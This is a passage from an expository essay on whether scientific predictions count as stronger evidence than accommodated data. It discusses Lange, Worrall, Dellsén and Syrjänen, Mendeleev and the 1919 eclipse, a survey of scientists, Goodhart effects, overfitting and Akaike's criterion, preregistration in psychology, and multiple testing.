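Lange concludes that the contrast in Maher's original example depends on whether the theory is an *arbitrary conjunction*, a set of claims in which evidence for one gives no support to the others, rather than on whether the data were predicted or accommodated. "The sun is made of helium, and 17 is a prime number" is an arbitrary conjunction. A random-looking list of tosses seems to be one too, so agreement with the first 99 items gives no support to the claim about the last. But if someone predicts all 99, we start to suspect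 that something we haven't noticed connects them, and if the results alternate, we can see the connection.

Lange suggests that scientists who accommodate data tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. For example, when Hendrik Lorentz added the contraction hypothesis to his theory of electricity and magnetism, evidence for the contraction didn't support the rest of the theory, or vice versa. But an expert who can see how the parts of a theory fit together can judge directly whether it is an arbitrary conjunction, without asking whether the theory or the data came first.

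### Why predictions seem to count for more

The dispute is much older than Maher's coin. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory that predicted surprising results could not have done so by chance and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later took Mill's side and explained why so many people disagreed. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, whereas someone who proposes it afterwards may have no reason except that it fits. The early hypothesis is then better supported because of the extra reason, not because of the timing. Keynes thought that if the early hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it first added nothing to its support.

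Howson developed the same idea for theories with free parameters. Suppose two theories start out equally probable, and the first entails a result that the second gives only with the right parameter value. The adjusted version of the second theory ends up less probable than the first theory, but only because that version was less probable to begin with.

Kelly made the same point about simple and complex theories, and the same reply applies. Priors explain the difference between the finished versions, but the evidence favours the theory that predicted the result over the general theory that someone had to adjust to fit it.

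Worrall makes a similar division. He treats a theory as a core claim and more specific claims that fill in its details. The core claim of the wave theory of light, for instance, is that light is a wave. This doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but we can calculate it from the spacing of the bright and dark bands that appear when we shine the light through two slits. The bands then support the more specific theory that sodium light is a wave of this length, but only if we already have other reasons to think that light is a wave. Worrall calls this *conditional* confirmation. The measurement by itself typically doesn't support the core claim.

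If the specific theory then predicts the pattern from a single slit, with the wavelength already settled, that also supports the core. A core also gains support from results that follow from it without any adjustment. For example, the planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus's theory implies that this must happen, because we are watching from a planet that passes some planets and is passed by others. In Ptolemy's system, astronomers had to add smaller circles to the orbits and adjust them to reproduce what they saw.

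Worrall's distinction applies to the urn. If the draws were random, the 300 black tickets are excellent evidence that about 30% of the tickets are black, but they are no evidence that the draws were random, since random drawing could have given any number of black tickets. Similarly, if we already have good reason to accept Adler's theory, what the child did may be good evidence about which feelings of inferiority the child has, but it doesn't give us that reason. Adler's thousand cases might support a thousand diagnoses, each on the condition that the theory is true, without supporting the theory itself.

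Schindler points out in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* that Worrall has put his view in two ways that don't quite agree. Sometimes Worrall asks whether the scientist *used* the data to construct the theory, and sometimes whether the theory has a free parameter that the data *could* fix. The second version seems better for judging how well the evidence supports a theory, because a theory has the same free parameters however its author thought of it.

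Peter Lipton and Roger White both think that the biography can still be informative. Lipton's reason is that accommodation invites fudging. A scientist who already knows the right answer has a motive to reach it by any means, even if the result is an awkward theory like that of phlogiston with negative weight. A scientist who is making a prediction doesn't know which way to fudge. In principle, other scientists could just look at the finished theory and see whether it is awkward. But people are poor judges of this, especially about their own theories, so it can be useful to know that fudging was impossible. (Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober have a related worry, that someone who has seen all the data may overfit them.)

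As White and others have noticed, a theory entails certain data as a matter of logic, and nothing causes it to. So a common argument for prediction is mistaken when it claims that only a theory's truth can explain why it fits data that nobody built it to fit. We need to explain instead why the theorist *chose* a theory that entailed the data. Perhaps the theorist designed it to do so. If not, the success suggests that the theorist has a good way of finding true theories, just as a series of bullseyes suggests that an archer can aim, unless the archer painted the targets around the arrows afterwards.

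Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly collects data, adjusts a theory to fit them, and then announces as a prediction that an experiment will produce those results. The experiment is repeated in public and the prediction succeeds. This is clearly dishonest, but if it makes no difference whether a theory predicts data or accommodates them, it is hard to say what the lie was about. Lipton and White answer that the scientist misled everyone about how much room there was for fudging and about how good the scientist is at finding true theories, even though the theory and the data are exactly what they appear to be.

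Douglas and Magnus think that much of the value of prediction comes from gaps in our knowledge. Someone who fully understood a theory and all the evidence for it would have much less use for the theorist's track record. Working scientists never understand that much, and people who rely on experts understand even less.

In Hempel's example, Balmer's formula contains one constant and gives a wavelength for each whole number from 3 upwards. A single line fixes the constant, and the other lines then support the formula whether or not Balmer had seen them. But he also had to find the formula, and we may not know how many others he tried first. If he tried thousands, a good fit to a few lines might be a coincidence. A good fit to lines he had never seen makes this much less likely. The more lines the formula fits, the less it matters when he saw them, because one person could not try enough formulas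 to find one that simple by luck.

### When accommodation is safer

Experimenters who know what a theory predicts may fudge their data to fit it, just as theorists may fudge a theory to fit known data. The physicist Steven Weinberg remarked that when Einstein predicted that the sun would bend light, he didn't know what the experiment would show, but the experimenters knew what he had predicted.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has already announced a prediction has a motive to invent data that agree with it or to leave out data that don't. If the data come first, the scientist has no hypothesis to protect and can honestly choose one that fits the data. So, other things being equal, we should be more confident that accommodated data are accurate than that predicted data are.

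Scientists can report effects that don't exist without intending to deceive anyone. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made electric sparks look slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists also reported seeing the effect, although N-rays do not exist. Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance predicted three yellow peas for every green one in one generation, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher concluded that someone, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of Mendel's data to match what Mendel expected. In surveys, about 2% of scientists admit to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% say they know of colleagues who have.

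To work out how much this matters, Dellsén uses a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. If D is the claim that the reported data are accurate, the new probability of the hypothesis is:

P<sub>new</sub>(H) = P(H|D) × P<sub>new</sub>(D) + P(H|not-D) × P<sub>new</sub>(not-D)

Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.2 if they aren't. If H accommodates the data and we are therefore 99% sure they are accurate, the probability of H is about 0.79. If H predicted the data and we are therefore only 90% sure, it is 0.74.

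Dellsén doesn't claim that accommodation is better overall. Its advantage disappears if you collected the data yourself and shrinks if other people can easily check the data. When we are unsure about both the theorist's methods and the data, prediction and accommodation each have an advantage, and there may be no simple way to tell which is larger.

The argument also assumes, often falsely, that scientists have nothing at stake until they have formulated the hypothesis. Adler settled on his diagnosis of the child after hearing about the case, but he had been committed to his general theory for years. A researcher with a favourite theory can bias the data towards it before deciding on the details. The advantage Dellsén describes is clearest when the people who collected the data couldn't have cared about the theory, as with the astronomers who measured Mercury's orbit before Einstein was born.

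Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, goes further and rejects any general advantage for predictions of data that the theorist didn't use. Syrjänen accepts that accommodation carries risks, but argues that prediction has matching ones. Where prediction does have an advantage, a theory can often make up for it by accommodating more data. Syrjänen also thinks it would be strange to have less confidence in general relativity if astronomers had happened to discover the bending of light before Einstein started work.

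Syrjänen is also unconvinced that a successful prediction shows a theory to be true. Many scientists compete over long periods, and we mostly hear about the theories that succeeded. If 1,000 people each guess ten tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, and that person's record will impress anyone who hasn't heard about the others. This objection has limits, because even if everyone alive guessed 99 tosses, the chance that anyone would get them all right would be negligible. Successful predictions in science presumably fall between these extremes, and we can rarely count the attempts.

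Syrjänen would instead judge theories by four "predictive virtues": veridicality, specificity, scope and counterfactual depth. All four are properties of the theory, not of how someone came to propose it.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

Philosophers have often tried to settle the argument by looking at what scientists found convincing. Their favourite case is the periodic table. Dmitri Mendeleev noticed that when he arranged the more than 60 known elements by atomic weight, similar properties recurred at regular intervals. The pattern had gaps, and in 1871 he claimed that they belonged to undiscovered elements. He described three in detail and called them eka-aluminium, eka-boron and eka-silicon.

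Chemists were sceptical at first. Earlier attempts to find patterns among the elements had gone badly, and when John Newlands presented one to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Between the mid-1870s and 1886, other chemists found all three elements Mendeleev had predicted, now called gallium, scandium and germanium.

Maher points out that chemists became much more confident about the third element Mendeleev had predicted after the discovery of the first two. Mendeleev's table of 1871 contained 62 elements, so these discoveries only increased the number that fitted the pattern from 62 to 64. Maher thinks this change is far too small to explain the chemists' increased confidence, unless they gave predicted elements much more weight than accommodated ones.

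This seems a good argument, though counting elements understates the evidence. Mendeleev had some freedom in how he arranged the 62 elements, and chemists couldn't easily tell how much of the pattern came from his arrangement. He had no such freedom with gallium, because he had published its properties before it was discovered. Its discovery was good evidence for his method, which chemists had suspected was just arbitrary manipulation of numbers, and therefore for his other predictions.

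Historians disagree about whether Mendeleev's successful predictions helped his periodic table win acceptance. Stephen Brush, who usually finds that scientists don't care whether a result was new, concluded in 1996 that they did in this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Scerri and John Worrall disputed this in a detailed history in 2001. In their view, the table's reception fits Worrall's theory, on which data can count fully even if everyone already knew them. The Davy Medal that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882, after two of the elements he predicted had been discovered, is weak evidence for Brush, because Mendeleev shared it with Lothar Meyer, who had worked out a similar table but made no comparable predictions.

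Douglas and Magnus doubt that cases like this can decide the matter. Mendeleev's table predicted new elements and also made sense of many known facts, and it is hard to tell afterwards which impressed people.

### The bending of light

General relativity offers a cleaner comparison because it explained a result astronomers already knew, the movement of Mercury's orbit, and predicted one nobody had observed, the bending of light by the sun. Newspapers were much more excited about the bending of light. In November 1919 Joseph Thomson, the president of the Royal Society, told the *New York Times* that he couldn't put Einstein's theory into words for ordinary readers, but that anyone could understand that Einstein had made a prediction and the eclipse had confirmed it.

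Brush argued in 1989 that although the eclipse brought the theory much publicity, most scientists gave the bending of light no more weight than Mercury's orbit. He noticed that physicists often say a theory "predicts" a result when they only mean that the result follows from it, whether or not anyone already knew it. He thought philosophers who give forecasts more weight applied a "double standard for theorists and observers", since they suspect theorists of adjusting their theories but trust observers to report honestly.

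If Brush is right about the physicists, their attitude was reasonable. Nothing in Einstein's theory could be adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit, so there was little room for fudging. (Historians disagree about whether Mercury influenced how he built the theory.) The eclipse results, by contrast, needed some interpretation. The astronomers rejected one set of photographs from Sobral, Brazil, that appeared to count against Einstein, because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror.

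The astronomers' claim about the mirror was itself a hypothesis built to fit awkward data. Mayo defends it as legitimate, because they had good evidence that something had gone wrong with the mirror. The philosopher Robert Hudson thinks it was reasonable to doubt their explanation. Either way, the astronomers knew which answer would support Einstein when they decided which photographs to trust, which nobody measuring Mercury in the nineteenth century could have known.

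### A survey of 492 scientists

Schindler took a more direct approach and asked scientists what they thought. The online survey covered 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, all of whom had a PhD or were studying for one. It asked them what is better evidence for a scientific theory, and they could choose one of three answers:

| Better evidence for a theory | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
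|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena that it correctly predicts | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena that it explains | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

A small majority of natural scientists preferred predictions, which is more than Brush's historical work would suggest, but only about 44% of all 492 scientists did. Social scientists are less enthusiastic. Schindler suggests that they may undervalue prediction, or may study things so complicated that they are hard to predict reliably. Given Meehl's complaint about psychology, social scientists may also have noticed that many successful predictions in their fields aren't very impressive.

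The survey also found that about a quarter of the natural scientists (26.2%) and social scientists (24.6%) thought scientists should never use ad hoc hypotheses. Most said that such hypotheses were acceptable in certain circumstances, for example if they were testable, if they helped to develop a new theory, or if there was no alternative. When Schindler asked what makes a hypothesis ad hoc, about 60% of each group of scientists agreed that it lacks independent empirical support, and more than half agreed that it has many free parameters.

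These answers fit the view that accommodation is a warning sign and not a fault in itself. But the people who chose to take part may have been unusually interested in philosophy, and another 226 people started the survey but didn't finish it. Schindler also deliberately left open whether the theory had explained the known phenomena in an ad hoc way. So someone who thinks a prediction is better evidence in itself would have given the same answer as someone who values it only because it shows that nobody fudged the theory.

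## What goes wrong when theories are selected for fit

Schindler asked scientists in a survey what would be better evidence for a single theory. But most theories we hear about have already been chosen over rivals. If they were chosen for how well they fit, a good fit is weaker evidence for them than it would be for a theory picked at random. How much weaker depends on what the rivals were like, and we can calculate it in a small example.

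### A hundred and twenty theories

Suppose a field has made ten yes/no observations, which could have come out in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways, and has 120 theories about them. One theory is right and predicts all ten results. Another 99 are wrong but definite. Each predicts one sequence unrelated to the truth, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten results. The remaining 20 are wrong and adjustable, so their supporters can make them match anything.

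The right theory fits perfectly, and so do all 20 adjustable ones. The 99 definite theories add an average of 99/1,024, or about 0.1, perfect fits by luck. That makes about 21.1 perfect fits, only one of which belongs to the right theory. If we pooled the perfect fits from many fields like this one and picked one at random, it would have about a 5% chance of being right.

The result changes a great deal with the number of adjustable theories:

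| Adjustable theories | Perfect fits, on average | Share of perfect fits that are right | Bayes factor from a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 91% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21.1 | 5% | 5.9 |
| 200 | 201.1 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

The last column is for someone who learns that a theory fits without knowing what kind it is. The right theory is certain to fit, while a wrong one fits with probability 1/1,024 if all the wrong theories are definite, about 17% if 20 of them are adjustable, and about 67% if 200 are. The data and the right theory are the same in every row. Fit is a good sign of truth only when most of the theories that fit do so because they are right.

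More data won't help. Going from 10 observations to 20 almost eliminates lucky matches, but the adjustable theories still fit, so the right theory's share stays at about 5%.

Penalizing the adjustable theories for their flexibility does help. A vague theory that spread its probability evenly over the 1,024 sequences would give the actual one a probability of 1/1,024. If we count each adjustable theory's success as 1/1,024 of a perfect fit, the 20 of them together add only about 0.02, and the right theory's share goes back up to about 90%. Even with 200 adjustable theories, it would be about 77%. This is the simplest form of the marginal-likelihood penalty. But to apply it, we need to know which theories are adjustable, and we can't learn that from the fit.

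So far the number of adjustable theories has been fixed. Goodhart's law applies when selecting for fit changes that number. Suppose journals start to publish only theories that fit all ten results. Supporters of the 99 definite but wrong theories now have a reason to add whatever assumptions would make their theories fit. If 50 of these theories become adjustable, the right theory's share of the perfect fits drops from 5% to 1.4%. Requiring fit has therefore weakened the link with truth that led the journals to choose it.

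### Which kind of Goodhart effect is this?

Philosophers who worry about accommodation usually call the problem fudging or overfitting. Some machine-learning researchers describe overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four kinds, but they have policy and machine learning in mind, so applying their categories to scientific theories takes some interpretation.

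In the *regressional* kind, the measure equals the thing we want plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for noise. Here the noise is lucky matches. If the field had 10,000 definite wrong theories and no adjustable ones, about ten would match all ten results by luck, and the right theory's share would be only 9%. More data does help in this case, since with 20 observations the share would be 99%.

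The *extremal* kind occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Suppose observers record each result wrongly 10% of the time. Over 20 observations, the right theory will typically match 18 of the recorded results, and it will match all 20 only about 12% of the time. An adjustable theory can match all 20 every time, which makes it about eight times as likely as the right one to do so. A theory that matches 18 is therefore much more likely to be right than one that matches 12, but matching all 20, any errors included, is a bad sign.

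Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect *adversarial* when someone with different goals exploits the measure, such as a theorist who cares more about publication than truth. This doesn't describe Adler very well, since he seems to have believed his diagnoses, but sincere adjustments inflate a theory's fit just as much as cynical ones.

Their *causal* kind includes a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the scores without teaching them anything. Adding an assumption after the result is known is rather similar, because it improves the theory's fit without making its core idea any more likely to be true.

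The analogy is loose in one respect. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where a government that relies on a statistical pattern can change the behaviour that produced it. Choosing theories by their fit changes which theories people propose and remember, but not the planets or patients they study. The Bayes factor between two definite theories is therefore the same whether or not anyone has been selecting for fit. However, the rule of thumb that a theory which fits is probably right becomes less reliable.

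### Overfitting

Theories with a few free parameters lie between the definite and the adjustable ones. They risk *overfitting*, which means matching the chance features of a data set along with its real pattern. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points on a graph, as long as none is directly above another. If the points contain measurement errors, the curve will follow those too, and it may predict an eleventh point very badly.

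In *No need to be indirect*, Vanhasbroeck, Yu and Ariens retell a story in which the physicist Freeman Dyson dropped a project on the strong nuclear force after showing his calculations to Enrico Fermi. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters Dyson had used, then quoted his friend John von Neumann, who used to say that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five.

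In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to put a price on each parameter. He wanted to estimate how well a model would predict new data from the same source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula as:

Estimated predictive accuracy of M = log P(Data | L(M)) − k

Here L(M) is the version of the model M that fits the data best, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and the logarithm is natural.

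Suppose the true model doesn't need a particular parameter. Estimating it from the data will still improve the fit a little, because it will follow some of the noise. With a reasonable amount of data, this raises the logarithm of the likelihood by about half a unit on average. New data will contain different noise, so the same estimate will lower the logarithm of the likelihood for that data by about half a unit. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the model's accuracy by about one unit for every parameter, which is roughly why one unit is subtracted for each.

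In the clinic with 20 patients, one theory gave every prediction a 50% chance of coming true, while another left the success rate open. If 12 predictions come true, the open theory fits better, with a log-likelihood of −13.46 at its best-fitting rate of 60%, against −13.86 for the fixed theory. But the formula subtracts 1 for the open theory's one parameter, which lowers its score to −14.46, so Akaike's criterion favours the fixed theory. If 18 predictions come true, the open theory scores −7.50 against −13.86, and the criterion clearly favours it.

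Akaike's score estimates how well a model will predict, not the probability that it is true. A simple model known to be false can predict better than a true one whose many parameters nobody can estimate accurately. The score also depends on the number of parameters, which can be a poor guide to a model's flexibility. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mention a simple type of equation that can produce either steady decay or oscillation, depending on the values of its few parameters. It isn't clear what we would count as a parameter in Adler's theory.

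### Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator

Overfitting provides another reason to care whether a theory predicted its data. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes her theory after seeing only the first part and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing a theory. Should we expect Penny's theory to predict new data better than Annie's?

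Hitchcock and Sober answer that it depends on what else we know. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, it will predict equally well for both. If their theories differ but we can calculate an Akaike score for each, we should compare the scores, and the theories' history adds nothing.

The history matters when we can't see the theories or don't know how the two scientists arrived at them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all theorists overfit, and that overfitted theories predict new data accurately 10% of the time while other theories do so 80% of the time. Penny's successful prediction raises the probability that she didn't overfit from 50% to about 89%. Annie's theory would have fitted her data whether or not she overfitted, so its good fit leaves that probability at 50% for her.

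Hitchcock and Sober conclude that accommodation is a defective method only if the scientist does nothing to guard against overfitting. Annie could use Akaike's criterion, or she could use *cross-validation*, which means setting aside part of her data, fitting her theory to the rest, and checking how well it predicts the part she set aside. But if she tries 500 versions and keeps the one that best predicts that part, she has selected the theory for its fit to that part too, and will need new data to find out how good it is.

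Hitchcock and Sober don't say how often real scientists resemble Annie at her most careless. Without knowing this, we can't say how much a successful prediction should reassure us in a particular case.

### Good fits in psychology

In 2000 Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that psychologists were making a mistake when they gave credence to theories with free parameters because they closely fitted data. Someone who learns only that a theory fits doesn't know three things:

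- how flexible the theory is, or in other words what it could not have fitted
- how variable the data are, and so how firmly they rule out what the theory could not have fitted
- how likely other outcomes were, since the theory might have fitted any plausible result

Suppose a theory of attention implies that a warning tone will speed up people's reactions by between 10 and 30 milliseconds, depending on a free parameter. Before the experiment, anything from a slowdown of 100 milliseconds to a speed-up of 100 seemed equally plausible. We say that a result fits if it is within two standard errors of the range the theory allows. The experiment finds a speed-up of 20 milliseconds, which fits. If the standard error is 3 milliseconds, only 16% of the plausible results would have fitted, so the success is fairly impressive. If the standard error is 40, 85% would have fitted, so the success means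 very little.

The same success would also give the theory little support if the theory had allowed any effect from −90 to 90 milliseconds, or if everyone had already expected a speed-up of 10 to 30 milliseconds. A graph of the theory's curve running through the data would look much the same in all these cases.

Roberts and Pashler also looked to the history of psychology for support, and found no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. This finding is suggestive, but it depends on what counts as progress, and most theories supported in other ways have presumably not led to much progress either. Their argument about the missing information seems stronger because it doesn't depend on the historical record.

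They recommend working out which outcomes the theory rules out, checking how firmly the data agree with those limits, and asking whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted the theory. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues cite Wolf Vanpaemel's 2020 work on the subject for the view that the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the prediction was beforehand and whether competing theories also make it. In the reaction-time example, this means comparing the range the theory allows with the range that was plausible without it, and checking how much of the theory's range its rivals also allow.

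In *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024) show how much can go wrong even when the theories are simple and precise. They reanalysed an influential 2008 study of visual memory and its replications, in which people saw several coloured squares and, after a short delay, judged whether one had changed. On one theory, a person either remembers a square perfectly or guesses, while on the other, memories vary continuously in strength.

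The experimenters varied how often the squares changed, which makes people more or less willing to report a change, and plotted the rate of correct reports against the rate of false alarms. The all-or-none theory predicts a straight line, and the continuous theory predicts a curve. The 2008 results favoured the line. But the line and the curve nearly coincide over part of the graph, and the data from several experiments fell there, so a good fit for one theory was hardly evidence against the other. The comparison also relied on auxiliary assumptions that nobody had checked and that turned out to be false. Once Robinson and colleagues had tested these assumptions and found conditions under which the theories made clearly different predictions, the continuous theory did better.

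Some psychologists have responded to problems like these by relying less on fit and more on whether a theory reproduces well-established phenomena. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues think this goes too far, because a flexible theory can reproduce phenomena as easily as it can fit data. One of their examples compares two models of how long moods last. In the first, a mood fades by the same proportion at each step, so a fraction φ<sup>j</sup> remains after j steps. In the second, the fraction is βδ<sup>j</sup>. If β is 1, the two models are identical, so the second can reproduce steady fading perfectly even if its extra parameter corresponds to nothing in anyone's mind.

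They simulated 20 short series of moods using the simpler model and then fitted both models to the results. On the usual version of Akaike's score, which multiplies the formula above by −2 so that lower is better, the simpler model got −15.44 and its rival −14.40. These scores imply that the rival fitted slightly better, by about 0.48 units of log-likelihood. A useless parameter typically brings this sort of gain by fitting noise, and the gain was too small to offset the one-unit penalty for the extra parameter. But the difference in scores was small, so it would be rash to be confident about which model had produced the data.

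### Is preregistration the answer?

Many psychologists blame their field's failed replications on researchers who don't separate exploring data from testing a hypothesis. The standard remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. Szollosi and Donkin argue in *Arrested Theory Development* that preregistration doesn't address the main problem, which is an abundance of flexible theories. They think a good theory is hard to vary, meaning that it explains what it is supposed to explain, agrees with other good theories, and can't easily be adapted to explain anything else. They recommend criticising theories by argument and doubt that changes in method can solve the problem.

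The example with 120 theories suggests that they are partly right, because preregistration does deal with flexibility, at least for a single test. If supporters of the 20 adjustable theories had to register a sequence before the observations were made, each theory would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect fit. This is the same penalty that brought the right theory's share back to 90%, and nobody would need to work out which theories were adjustable to apply it.

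Preregistration does not stop supporters of an adjustable theory from explaining away a failed prediction. When the registered sequence turns out to be wrong, they can say that they registered the wrong version of the theory and go on to the next test as if it had not failed. Only someone who examines the theory itself can show that it would have survived any result. It is hard to say whether this problem or the one that preregistration addresses has done psychology more harm, but a field that registered every study and never criticised its theories could go on for a long time without abandoning any of them, however many predictions failed.

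### Explanations that connect everything

People also select theories for how much they explain when they have no data to fit. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, suggest that the qualities people like in explanations correspond to different parts of a Bayesian calculation, and that people go wrong when they give some parts too much weight.

Their starting point is that the logarithm of a posterior is a sum. For an explanation H and facts x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, leaving out a constant that is the same for every explanation:

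log P(H|x) = Σ log P(x<sub>i</sub>|H) + log [P(x|H) / Π P(x<sub>i</sub>|H)] + log P(H)

Π means that we multiply the separate probabilities. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call the first term *descriptiveness*, which measures how well the explanation accounts for each fact on its own. The next term, *co-explanation*, measures how much more probable the explanation makes the whole pattern than it would be if the facts were independent. The last term is the prior, which reflects simplicity and background knowledge.

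Suppose two ministers resign in the same week. The coincidence hypothesis gives each resignation a probability of 0.1 and treats the two as independent, so the probability of both is 0.01. The hypothesis that a secret group forced them out also gives each resignation a probability of 0.1, but the group would nearly always have removed both ministers or neither, so the probability of both is 0.09. The hypotheses are equally descriptive because they give each resignation the same probability, but the plot scores higher on co-explanation by a factor of 9.

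Now suppose the plot needed 50 people to keep quiet, and each had an independent 95% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody talked is about 8%, which more than cancels the factor of 9. We also have to account for how probable such a plot was to begin with. Someone who is persuaded by the connection but ignores how unlikely the secrecy was will believe in the plot.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo think conspiracy theories often appeal to people in this way. Such theories explain odd details that the official story leaves out and connect events that otherwise seem unrelated. They look simple at first, but their supporters have to keep adding to them to explain the contrary evidence and why the cover-up has worked. Some experimental evidence supports this account. People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, which suggests a general habit of weighing explanations badly.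 In another experiment, leading people to see illusory patterns in neutral material such as stock returns also increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

The account is still tentative, and people don't always prefer the explanation that connects more. In one study, participants considered why a woman painted her nails in the shower. They tended to think she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug rather than that she had obsessive-compulsive disorder, though the disorder would have connected this habit with many others. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also point out that some conspiracy theories are true. A real plot would connect the facts too, so co-explanation is good evidence as long as we weigh it alongside everything else.

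### When predictions become the target

Rewarding risky predictions instead of fit can cause the same trouble, because a successful prediction is also only a sign of truth. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, which may not be true, of a reward that the British authorities in India offered for dead cobras. Some people supposedly began to breed cobras to collect it. Likewise, if we reward successful predictions, we should expect people to look for ways to produce them without developing truer theories.

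Mayo (1996), in *Hunting and Snooping*, uses a study from the late 1940s as an example. Freudian theories of the time implied that certain ways of feeding, weaning and toilet-training babies would help them develop well-adjusted personalities. Researchers looked for these effects in records of children and found some. For instance, children who had been weaned gradually were more likely to have "high social standards", and late bladder training was associated with little nail-biting.

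The researchers ran 460 tests, each with a one in 20 chance of producing a significant correlation if there was no real effect. By chance alone, they could expect about 23 significant results, and they got 18. About half of the 23, or 11.5, would be in the direction the Freudians expected, and the researchers found 11. Taken alone, each of these 11 results looks like a successful risky prediction. William Sewell, who reported the study in 1952, denied that they supported Freudian theory as strongly as they would have if nobody had tested anything else. The statistician Leslie Kish agreed, and warned of discovering "an improbable random event through sheer diligence".

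Clark Glymour and three colleagues, including Kevin Kelly, objected that this argument assumes the worst case, in which none of the correlations is real. Researchers usually have good reason to think that at least some are. This is a fair point, but the number of real correlations matters a lot. Suppose the tests detect 80% of real effects. If half of the 460 correlations were real, about 94% of the significant results would be right. If only 1% were real, about 14% would be. As with the 120 theories, a success is a sign of truth only if most successes happen because the theory is right. The infant-training study produced fewer successes than chance would have, so it gives little reason to think that many of its correlations were real.

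Like the drug company that searched for a group its drug had helped, the researchers Mayo criticizes search for a correlation and then report it as if it were the only one they had tested.

Forecasts of the future are open to the same abuse. A theorist might make 100 predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true if the theory is worthless and a 50% chance if it is right. If five come true, a book that describes only those successes, each with a Bayes factor of 10, appears to present evidence of 100,000 to 1 for the theory. But each of the 95 failures has a Bayes factor of about 0.53, so the whole record counts against the theory by more than 10<sup>21</sup> to 1.

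A public register of predictions would let readers do this calculation themselves. It would help less with Syrjänen's worry about competing theorists, because about five in every 100 worthless theories would succeed if each registered a single prediction.
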